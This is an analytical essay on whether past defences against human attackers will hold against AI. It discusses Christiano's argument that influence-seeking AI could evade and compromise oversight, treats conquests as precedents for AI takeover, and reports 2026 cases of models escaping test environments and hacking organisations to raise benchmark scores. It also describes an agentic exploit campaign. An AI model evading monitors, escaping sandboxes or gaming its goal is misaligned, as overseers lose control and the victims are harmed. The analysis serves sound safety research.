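# Whether past successes against human adversaries carry over to superhuman AI

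## The argument that history covers only human adversaries

Much of public life depends on defences that people built against other people. Mail providers filter spam, software companies repair the flaws that malware authors use, competition authorities prosecute cartels, and states deter one another. None of these stops every attack, but most societies tolerate the attacks that succeed. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this experience applies to a future in which the attacker may be an AI system, or one person directing thousands of them. One argument against relying on it is that past attackers were human, which limited how fast they could think, how many helpers they could hire and how far they could trust those helpers.

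Tests of breaking into company computer networks show how AI attackers differ from human ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated networks for them to attack. gentic.news reported that one such break-in has 32 steps and that the institute estimates human experts need about 20 hours for it; a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute then built a harder network, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50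 of computing. Fifty dollars buys very little of a human specialist's time, and someone with enough computers could use the model to attack a hundred companies at once, which a specialist cannot do. However, the test had no security team on watch, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The test is therefore good evidence of what an attack costs but much weaker evidence of how a well-defended company would fare.

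### Terms

An adversary is an agent that observes a defence and changes its behaviour to get round it. A hurricane is not an adversary, because it does not change course when a town strengthens its roofs. Adaptation is a change that either side makes in response to the other. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation by defenders as steps that reduce the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. One of its examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick particular employees into giving access to a company's systems. The company can make the attack harder to mount by hiding its staff's contact details, more likely to fail by training staff and letting few of them open sensitive files, and less rewarding if it succeeds by planting false documents on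 its servers.

A defender who limits the damage in this way can tolerate some successful attacks continuing. Defender parity is a state in which defenders adapt about as fast as attackers, so that losses stay tolerable without reaching zero. The speed this requires depends on the attacker, and the speed of repair varies a great deal even within one institution. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier gives two examples from a single American tax law of 2017. The law capped deductions for property taxes, and taxpayers tried to get around the cap by paying their 2018 taxes before the end of 2017. The tax authority ruled on this just before the year ended and mostly disallowed it. The same law contained a mistake that gave bereaved military families surprise tax bills, and Congress took about two years to correct it, in December 2019. Nobody could profit from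 that mistake, but one that a tax lawyer could exploit might have stayed uncorrected just as long.

In software, the equivalent of the taxpayers' trick is an exploit, a working method of attack that uses a flaw in a program. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. Patching after an attack is a reactive defence, which works only if the defender notices the attack and responds in time. A structural defence is in place before the attack and needs no response during it. For example, a closed network port stays closed however fast the attacker works.

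Human limits are the bounds that human thought, labour and mutual trust place on an adversary. People take time to think and act, which limits their speed. Each additional worker must be paid, which limits their scale. Conspirators quarrel, leak and inform on one another, which limits their coordination. Strategic skill, the ability to choose better actions than an opponent with the same resources and information, is also limited, since human attackers and defenders draw on the same range of talent.

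### Five premises and two conclusions

The argument that past success will not carry over has five premises:

1. Defenders kept parity with their adversaries in the past.
2. Those adversaries were bound by human limits on speed, scale, coordination and strategic skill.
3. Parity depended on those limits.
4. AI systems will exceed them.
5. Defenders will not gain equally from AI, or cannot trust what they gain.

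People draw two conclusions from these premises, often without distinguishing them. The weaker is that the historical record provides little evidence about adversaries without human limits, and the stronger is that defenders will lose to such adversaries.

Let E be the record of past parity, R the hypothesis that existing defences hold whether or not the attacker has human limits, and H the hypothesis that they hold only if the attacker has them. The record favours R over H to the extent that the ratio P(E | R) / P(E | H) is greater than 1. But if every past attacker had human limits, E is about equally probable on either hypothesis, so the ratio is close to 1. Someone who thought R and H equally likely before looking at the record should therefore still think so afterwards, which is the weak conclusion. The strong conclusion does not follow from this, because the record does not favour H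 over R either.

The weak conclusion therefore needs premises 2 and 4, but only a cautious form of premise 3, that parity may have depended on human limits. The strong conclusion needs premise 3 in full and also premise 5, because parity could survive an attacker's new powers if defenders acquire matching ones. Some writers confidently assert premise 1, including the economist Alex Tabarrok, who claims that the historical record shows stability. If premise 1 is false, there is no reassuring record to explain away, and the worry starts from losses that defenders are already suffering.

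Premise 2 is only roughly true, because some past attackers partly escaped a human limit. R and H imply different outcomes in those cases, so what happened can be evidence for one over the other. Schneier gives the example of high-frequency trading, in which programs follow strategies that people devised but carry them out faster than any person could.

A defender of the argument may object even to the weak conclusion that, if AI speeds up both sides equally, the old balance continues at a faster pace. The balance depends on more than the ratio between the two sides' speeds, because some defences take a fixed amount of time. A legislature that needs two years to amend a law may still need two years when both tax avoiders and tax inspectors have AI.

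### Christiano on detection, Schneier on institutions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave premise 3 its most general form in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training searches through a huge number of policies (ways of choosing actions) and keeps those that perform well by some measure. Christiano argues that a policy aimed at gaining influence would also perform well, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. He does not know how often training would produce such policies, but finds it very plausible that developers would encounter them by default. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved does not help much, because seeming well behaved then becomes the best way to gain influence.

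Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems", and holds that they depend on the suppressor "having some kind of epistemic advantage over the influence-seeker". The suppressor has to understand more than the system it is trying to catch, just as a tax inspector has to follow an accountant's reasoning to find hidden income. An influence-seeking system that outthinks its overseers can avoid detection, and may then compromise the oversight. Developers could automate the oversight with systems of equal ability, but Christiano replies that if they produce those systems by machine learning too, the same pressure towards influence-seeking acts on them. The second half of premise 5, that defenders cannot trust what they gain, depends on this claim.

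The essay offers reasoning but no measurements, and its central claim about training could be wrong. If Christiano's argument is sound, it establishes premise 3 for defences that depend on detection, because a monitor has to interpret behaviour correctly to recognise it as suspicious. It leaves the premise open for other defences, such as closed ports and missing permissions, which block actions without having to interpret them.

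Schneier supports premise 3 with an argument about institutions. He defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, so tax codes, markets and elections can have hacks as well as computers. People have limited time to search for hacks, and they consider punishment and their own reputation. Societies have ways of dealing with hacks, but Schneier writes that these "were developed when hackers were humans, and reflect the pace of human hackers". He argues that no system of government could cope with hundreds of new tax loopholes at once. Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, a magazine essay drawn from the same work, widens "pace" to speed, scale and scope, where scope concerns how many parts of life a hack can reach. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of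 Cybersecurity*, add sophistication as a fourth dimension. They note that an AI agent is useful to an attacker if it excels in any one of the four, and they see every sign that such agents will eventually excel in all of them. Their sophistication is close to strategic skill, their scope is mostly a matter of scale, and none of their dimensions corresponds to coordination.

Schneier accepts something like the weak conclusion and, for software at least, rejected the strong one in 2021. He expected flaw-finding AI to favour defenders in the long run, because companies can run it on their own code and fix the flaws before release. He thought the transition would be dangerous, because attackers would use the same tools on old code that nobody can patch. He expected tax law to follow the same course, provided that someone tests each bill for loopholes and the legislature can act on the findings.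 He made no forecast about the wider contest between offensive and defensive AI. By 2025 he and his co-authors were more pessimistic. They wrote that defenders had long assumed they would have time to patch a flaw after it became known, but "this is no longer the case." They also outlined a defence, which they labelled speculative, in which an organisation's own AI agents find and repair flaws in running software.

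### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject most of this argument. They treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control, comparable in importance to electricity. They answer premise 3 with the example of phishing, where the best defences are email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and staff training. These defences developed over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI-assisted attacks call for stronger versions of them, not different principles. They answer premise 4 by arguing that human slowness matters in few real tasks, and that AI systems should be compared with people who have AI to help them. They answer premise 5 with the offence-defence balance, which is the resources an attacker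 needs to succeed relative to the resources the defender uses. They think AI often shifts this balance towards defenders, because defenders can search their own systems first. They want policy to centre on resilience, meaning steps taken before harm occurs that limit the damage when it does, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and wide access to AI for defence.

Later essays have adjusted the emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that how fast society is transformed depends more on the speed of human and organisational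 change than on capability. They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, as one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow organisations is well supported for hospitals and factories, but it may not favour the defender. The organisations that must change their habits to patch, screen and monitor are mostly on the defending side, while a criminal with a rented model needs few people's approval. Their 2025 essay also excludes military AI, so it is of little use on hostile states. They concede that some resilience measures, including wide access to AI, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever existed. They disagree with Christiano mainly about whether such a system is possible, because they consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent.

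### Who or what is attacking

Premise 5 means something different when a person uses AI to attack than when an AI system attacks in pursuit of aims that no person gave it. Adkins and colleagues describe an example of the first case, in which a criminal had Anthropic's model Claude scout networks, break in, harvest passwords, choose which data to steal and set the size of the ransom. Christiano has the second case in mind. Schneier's report covers both AI that people use for hacking and AI systems that become hackers themselves, though he expects even the latter mostly to serve whoever controls them. In his example, a program finds a new tax loophole because some wealthy person wants to pay less tax.

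Real incidents cannot always be classed clearly as the work of a human adversary or an AI one. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a testing environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). No human attacker chose these targets. However, OpenAI's models were pursuing a goal their testers had set, a high benchmark score, and nobody had told them not to cheat (Kervin, *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, 2026). *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) rejects the language of rebellion altogether but grants that the systems pose risks. The incidents show AI systems choosing harmful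 means without instruction, but not pursuing harmful ends.

When a person is behind the attack, premise 5 depends on whether defenders, who can buy the same models or better ones, get them early enough and can act on the results. The attacker also has some human limits, since a criminal still has to collect the ransom and may go to prison. Equal access is much less reassuring if the AI system has aims of its own, because an automated defence may share the attacker's flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same measures, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, to protect against both kinds of adversary. That is plainly right for a closed port, but less clear for a monitoring system built on the same model as the attacker. They answer that defenders can at least examine the inside of an AI system for signs of deception, though they add that the value of this advantage depends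 on how the system is designed and how much defenders invest in techniques for examining it.

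## Whether the record shows defenders keeping pace

Maxwell Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) uses historical data to defend premise 1, that defenders kept parity with their adversaries. It examines whether large changes in technology brought the harm that people feared. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Cyberattacks still happen, but ransomware does not threaten a large share of the internet's economic output. Between 1400 and 2013, deaths in war per head of population varied a great deal from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects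 AI to break this pattern has a lot to prove.

Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that everyone in a real conflict has to defend as well as attack. An army that invades a country must then hold it, and hackers must keep other hackers out of their own machines. An invention that makes attacking easier therefore both helps and endangers everyone who adopts it, and may leave their relative power much the same. This explanation fits rival states well but criminals less well, since a gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom has only a few computers of its own to protect. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, argues that it may not fit an AI system at all. An AI system that did not need air could poison the atmosphere humans depend on at little risk to itself. O'Keefe calls the example crude, and it works only if the system no longer needs people to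 keep its power stations running.

In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok adds that defenders answer a new weapon by spending more. Nineteenth-century guns were inaccurate at long range, so an assassin had to get close to a president. Accurate rifles removed that protection, but the Secret Service could buy an armoured car and bulletproof glass. Suppose an asset is worth V to its owner and the cheapest defence that defeats the new weapon costs c. The owner will pay for the defence if c is less than V, so the owner loses at most the smaller of V and c. If $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective defence that costs less than $10 billion.

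The formula assumes that an effective defence exists and that the navy can install it before the drones arrive. It also changes Tabarrok's claim, because if defenders must spend more to keep their losses level, the offence-defence balance has shifted towards attackers even though parity has survived. Premise 1 requires only that parity survives, so the follow-up supports it better than the original essay does.

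Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest another reason old contests might look stable. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* models invasions and cyberattacks with contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into a chance of winning. As investment grows, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. An army too small to cover its border leaves gaps, and a larger invading force can use more of them. Once the defender has enough troops to cover the whole border, the gaps close. A long contest between sides that invest heavily could therefore look stable, while a new kind of attack would still be in the stage that favours the attacker.

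### What war deaths measure

O'Keefe objects that the number of war deaths does not measure the offence-defence balance. The balance is specific to a pair of opponents, and usually to a territory. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* illustrates this with invented countries. An invader might have to spend three times as much as its neighbour to take half of the neighbour's land, but only as much as the neighbour to take all of it, because a small population cannot defend everything at once. The term is no more precise in computing, where, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), it can refer to stability, the extent of damage, or how difficult an attack is.

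Deaths from war can even fall as attackers gain the advantage, the opposite of what theory would predict. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, proposes judging the balance by the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents indicate that defence had the advantage, and short wars with decisive battles indicate that offence did. By this test, defence dominated Europe from 1648 to 1789 and offence had gained by 1815 to 1914, yet wars were more frequent and on average bloodier in the earlier period. Fearon argues that a strong offence makes total defeat more likely, so rulers become more careful for fear of losing their thrones. The paper is a draft and covers only wars between European states, but it shows that a flat death rate could hide a large shift towards attackers if the shift also made them more cautious.

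Counting biological attacks has a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. If that is right, attacks are rare less because defences are good than because few people both want to attack and know how. The large fall in sequencing costs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because sequencing only reads DNA, while an attacker has to make a pathogen and spread it. And for someone on a small budget, a price that falls from a hundred times too high to ten times too high is still too high, so only the recent years of cheap sequencing count as a test.

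War deaths do bear directly on parity, which depends on whether losses stay tolerable. The trend is less comforting than it looks on Tabarrok's graph, where the scale is logarithmic. Each equal step upwards is a tenfold increase, so hundredfold swings look modest. With eight billion people alive, a rate of 100 deaths per 100,000 would mean eight million deaths in a year. O'Keefe reads the graph as showing that no conflict passed that rate before 1600 and that several did in each century afterwards. A reader commenting on O'Keefe's essay offers a different explanation. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly moved the global rate because the rest of the world was not fighting in it, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet. Wars may therefore have become more connected without becoming deadlier for the countries in them.

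Neither reading can be firm, because the early data are poor. Our World in Data's *Global death rate in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023) takes its figures from a catalogue by Peter Brecke, which is meant to include deaths from disease and starvation but is incomplete for the distant past and for places outside Europe. In a companion page, *Global deaths in violent political conflicts over the long run* (2023), Brecke calls the catalogue unfinished and finds it easy to believe that it could grow by 20% or more. If most of the missing wars are early ones, the real trend slopes downwards, and the rise that O'Keefe sees in the worst wars may partly disappear. That would support Tabarrok's view of the trend, but it would also mean that more of the past was intolerable.

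### Losses that never entered the record

The low rate of loss on the internet is poor evidence about the strength of defences, because losses are low partly due to people choosing what to expose to attack. Banks and shops moved online once customers could send payment details safely. If nobody had found a way to protect those details, the internet would have carried far less money, and criminals could still have stolen only a small share of it.

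People have put more and more of the economy online, which is better evidence and favours premise 1, because they would hardly have done so if they kept losing what they put there. But being careful about what to put online protects owners only against attackers they expect. A hospital that connected its records to the internet with today's criminals in mind cannot easily go back to paper when a stronger attacker appears.

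Encryption made much of that growth possible, and its history contradicts the title of Tabarrok's essay. In the Second World War, teams of exceptional mathematicians broke the German Enigma cipher, and the outcome of such contests was uncertain. Today anyone can download free software with encryption that no government is known to be able to break directly, though there are recent doubts about some algorithms. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, appeared only in the 1970s, after most experts had assumed it was impossible. So the offence-defence balance can move a long way, and here it moved towards defenders. But parity in this field came from a discovery that nobody could have counted on, so it gives little reason to assume that the next discovery will also favour the defence.

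The record also omits any catastrophe that left nobody to report it. Anyone who studies the record belongs to a civilisation that survived, and this would be true whether its defences were robust or merely lucky, so survival cannot show which they were. This objection holds for catastrophes that end record-keeping altogether, but for little else. When one people destroys another, the victors, the neighbours and the ruins usually leave some evidence. Worldwide death rates hide these cases because the end of a small nation barely changes the average.

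O'Keefe therefore suggests tracking territory as well as deaths. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago held much less than 1%. Farming, roads and writing also helped states grow, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of better weapons. It does show that a great many political communities lost their independence while the global death rate had no trend, and that even a temporary disadvantage was enough for them to lose it.

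Premise 1 is true, then, of most cybercrime and of the states that lasted. It is not true of history as a whole.

### Intelligence services and companies

Premise 2, that past adversaries had human limits, depends on whether "human limits" means the limits of one person or of an organisation. A state intelligence service employs thousands of people, keeps its files for decades and can spend years on one target, so it far exceeds any individual in labour and knowledge. Its analysts can also check one another's mistakes, but a person still has to think of its best ideas.

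Such services have often beaten the defences they faced. The German military kept trusting Enigma while Allied codebreakers read its messages. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, searched for the specific controllers that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges and made the centrifuges destroy themselves. It also fed normal readings to the monitoring system, so the operators did not understand what was happening until the damage was done. Most companies have never suffered such an attack, but few could have stopped one. They were safe mainly because they were not worth the effort, and because a government that attacks widely risks retaliation and exposes its methods.

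This leaves premise 2 true of organisations but not of individuals, and it makes premise 4 harder to satisfy, since an AI system has to exceed the abilities of an intelligence service, not just a talented criminal. It also weakens the weak conclusion as it applies to scale, because history does contain attackers with thousands of times the labour of one person. Their success depended on the defence. Good encryption held, and the services had to get round it by stealing keys or breaking into phones, but monitoring by operators who trusted their instruments failed. The encryption result is evidence for R, that defences hold against any attacker, and the monitoring result is evidence for H, that defences hold only if the attacker is limited. There is much less to learn about speed, because a large service takes longer to approve an operation than a lone hacker does, although the fastest computer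 worms partly escaped that limit.

Companies can also outgrow the people who are supposed to restrain them. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of the Indian subcontinent, with its own army, taxes and laws. It did this despite human limits. Its letters to London took months, and it depended on human employees and mostly Indian soldiers, who could refuse to serve it. In 1857, many of its soldiers rebelled.

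### The conquest of Mexico

Colonial conquest is a harder case for the premises, because the defenders lost to attackers with ordinary human minds. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec empire's Mexica rulers, surrendered in August 1521 after what Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan* describes as a brutal 75-day siege. Historians disagree about why the Mexica lost, and the answer affects what we can infer from the conquest about adversaries in general.

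In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend gives most weight to technology in explaining the Spanish conquest of Mexico, and she includes ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. Spanish bolts and bullets went through cotton armour. Local archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard with a gun, but their arrows did little against metal armour. The Mexica killed between 400 and 600 Spaniards on the narrow causeways when they drove them out of the city in 1520. Cortés then regrouped and fought on open ground for several weeks before one of his men died of wounds. Ships mattered even more than weapons. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, and the Mexica had no way to stop more from coming. They also knew almost nothing about where the ships came from, while educated Europeans had been reading printed reports about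 the Americas for a decade.

The Mexica adapted quickly. Their ruler, Moctezuma, had the coast watched from 1517 and received constant reports as the Spaniards marched inland. Mexica warriors made extra-long spears to reach horsemen, learned to zigzag their canoes so gunners could not aim at them, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They also used captured lances. But when they tried to use captured crossbowmen, either as teachers or as archers, the bolts went astray, and when they took a cannon, they had no powder for it and sank it in the lake. They understood the threat and found good answers to parts of it, but they could not build a foundry or an ocean-going fleet within two years.

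Other historians think local allies mattered most. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (2021), an essay for Oxford University Press's blog, that the invasion would have been impossible without them. The city-state of Tlaxcala had resisted the empire for decades, and it gave the Spaniards tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a refuge. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. Dyck reviews eight recent books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024) and finds that they have moved away from explaining the conquest by technology and disease. One of them, by Alan Covey, describes Incas in Peru who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

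Townsend accepts that the Spaniards needed allies, but argues that technology kept those allies on their side. When the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many allies left, and by Cortés's account they returned after another ship had brought powder and crossbows. Cortés had every reason to flatter himself, and the Spaniards had not created Tlaxcala's quarrels with the empire. Still, the two explanations are compatible, because Spanish equipment and reinforcements made the Spaniards worth joining, and the empire's enemies supplied the manpower. Tlaxcala also misjudged the Spaniards. Carballo explains that a victorious city in central Mexico normally took tribute and left local government alone, whereas Spain wanted direct control.

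Smallpox is the remaining explanation for the Aztec defeat. The journalist Mark Stevenson calls it the Europeans' most effective weapon and reports an estimate by the medical historian Carlo Viesca that it killed at least half of the capital's 300,000 people. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs* records that it also killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, within months. Townsend doubts that smallpox decided the war, because it struck the Spaniards' allies too. That argument is incomplete, because an epidemic probably does more harm to a crowded city under siege than to an army that can send for fresh troops.

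Conquests that happened without disease can help us judge its importance. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, cites the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Plague and civil war played no part, and in several battles the enemy had more cannon. Kokotajlo infers that a small force can conquer much larger ones with only a modest lead in technology and in strategic and diplomatic cunning, and that an AI system might do the same. Kokotajlo acknowledges not being a historian. The essay also starts from famous successes, but small forces sometimes lost. Origins describes a Spanish commander in Manila in 1603 who declared that 25 soldiers were enough for all of China, and who died attacking a larger force of Chinese rebels.

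Premise 2 still holds for the conquerors, who marched at walking pace, quarrelled constantly and made poor guesses about the country they were in. Parity failed anyway, so human limits on the attacker are not enough to guarantee it. Premise 3 is therefore incomplete. Besides shared human limits, parity required the defenders to have weapons, information and resources that roughly matched the attacker's, or enough time to acquire them. Fearon distinguishes the balance of power, which changes when only one side has an innovation, from the offence-defence balance, which is how attack compares with defence when both sides can use it. Mexico is a precedent for a world in which only attackers have AI, but a much weaker one for a world in which defenders have it too.

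The weak conclusion is still literally true, because no conquistador could think a thousand times faster than a Mexica general or copy himself. But the record includes several attackers with a large advantage, so it is misleading to say that it has no evidence about them. Some of them destroyed the societies they attacked even though the defenders adapted well, which is a reason not to take comfort from Tabarrok's averages. These cases do not establish the strong conclusion, partly because Cortés could not have taken Tenochtitlan without tens of thousands of people who had their own reasons to help him and could have refused.

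## Speed: attacks that finish before anyone can respond

Cortés and Moctezuma thought at the same speed, but for more than twenty years computer programs have been able to attack faster than anyone can react. The record therefore includes attackers faster than humans, and those cases help decide between R, the claim that existing defences hold against any attacker, and H, the claim that they hold only against a limited one.

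A reactive defence is a race. The defender has to detect the attack, decide what to do and carry out the repair, and prevents the harm only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(repair) < t(attack),

where t(attack) runs from the first sign of the attack to the harm. Because the three stages add up, a defender who detects an attack instantly still loses if the decision takes a week. The harm may also come well after the break-in. A thief who has entered a company's network may need days to find the valuable files, and the defender can use those days.

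The inequality does not include structural defences, such as a closed port. But to set one up in advance, someone has to foresee the route of attack, and closing a port also shuts out customers.

### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. The SQL Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reconstructed its spread, partly by monitoring unused addresses at the University of Wisconsin, where there was no ordinary traffic to mistake for the worm's. They recorded about 75,000 infected machines and think the true number was higher.

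Slammer picked internet addresses at random and sent each one a single packet that contained the whole worm. About 75,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, or roughly one in 57,000. Early on, each copy sent about 4,000 packets a second, so it would find a new victim about every 14 seconds, and the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same team's first report, gave a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one second.

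At that rate, one infected machine becomes 65,536 after 16 doublings and 75,000 after about 2 minutes 18 seconds. Slammer actually took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines. Part of the delay arose because more and more packets reached machines that already had the worm. The standard formula for an epidemic in a limited population accounts for this effect, and it puts the 90% mark at about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The larger cause was congestion, which slowed the worm before any defender had done anything. After about three minutes, the worm was sending 55 million packets a second, and many networks could carry no more. New copies then had to compete with old ones for the same connections and added little to the total.

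People responded quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used. This cleared the congestion, but Moore and colleagues found that it did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. To protect 99% of them, people would have had to act everywhere within about 80 seconds. Code Red, an earlier worm, doubled every 37 minutes in 2001 and would have needed about six hours to reach the same number of machines. Slammer was faster because it sent its packet to each address and moved on, whereas Code Red opened a connection and waited for a reply.

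The conditions also favoured the defenders. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise, and few essential services used the port it targeted. If the worm had used the same port as ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm. Slammer also carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted the terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle.

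The worm's author showed little strategic skill. Moore and colleagues describe the programming as decent but unremarkable, with much of the code borrowed from a published exploit and three mistakes in the part that chose addresses. A more careful author could have made the worm stop transmitting after ten minutes, and defenders might then never have identified many of the infected machines. The danger was already known, since *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) had described very fast worms the year before. Bradner (2003), in a column written two weeks after Slammer, noted that the paper's estimate of "well under an hour, possibly less than 15 minutes" had been too cautious.

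Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms had to become automatic. Some defences did, but much of the change was structural. In 2004, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, so unrequested packets no longer reached most programs. The next free edition of its database software had network access turned off by default. Microsoft had also published a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited six months before the attack, and automatic updating later delivered such patches to people who would never have looked for them.

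Worms kept spreading after Slammer. Conficker infected millions of machines from 2008, and WannaCry, which encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread around the world in 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. But nothing as fast as Slammer has caused comparable disruption since. This is probably due in part to better default settings and in part to criminals' motives, because a thief who wants to keep using a stolen machine has reason not to flood its network.

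### The Flash Crash and trading halts

The same problem has occurred in financial markets without an attacker planning it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 600 points in five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about twenty. A joint report published that September by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to an investment firm's program for selling $4.1 billion of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price later). The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the selling program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than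 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

An automatic pause stopped the fall in futures. The Chicago exchange had programmed its systems to halt trading when pending orders threatened to move the price too far, and at 2:45:28 they halted it for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Because the exchange had made the decision in advance, nobody had to understand what was happening, and t(decide) in the inequality above was almost zero.

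Individual shares had no such protection. Some traded at one cent and others at $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The United States had introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but they required a larger fall than that day's. Within weeks, regulators approved a five-minute trading pause for any large company's shares if their price moved 10% in five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands that follow each share's recent average, and lowered the first threshold for halting the whole market to a 7% fall. In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days.

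Trading halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300, and traders struggled to price funds whose component shares had stopped trading. Publishing the threshold for a halt also gives people a reason to sell before the market reaches it. In 2016, a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the Flash Crash. Researchers dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash, but his case shows that a person can exploit the fast, predictable reactions of other people's programs. A cleverer opponent could look for ways to exploit the halts too.

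Slammer and the Flash Crash are evidence for R where defences are structural and for H where they are reactive. In both cases, people responded too slowly, then put rules in place that did not depend on a fast human response. But neither the worm nor the trading programs searched for a way round the new rules, so these cases are evidence about speed without strategic skill.

### Attacks with AI in 2026

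The timing of an AI-run attack campaign against PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing, is known in unusual detail. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through decoy machines, traced the campaign to one operator, who probably speaks Russian. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August. The operator started work on 31 August, using OpenAI's Codex, a program for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents compared the software before and after the patch, wrote exploits and tested them on a practice network. Just under four hours after starting, they broke into a real victim's server in Australia. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the same sequence from files the operator left behind, in which research became, within hours, a tool for attacking many targets.

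The full campaign started the next morning. Hundreds of agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the following afternoon, they had reached at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The operator had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China, but they hit some of them anyway.

The agents got in quickly and collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the servers, but GreyNoise saw them gain full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Those takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes, too little time for most schools to react. At many other victims, the agents worked fast but their human operator did not follow up for days, which left time to warn the victims. A web firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach the server, blocked the attack on at least one target.

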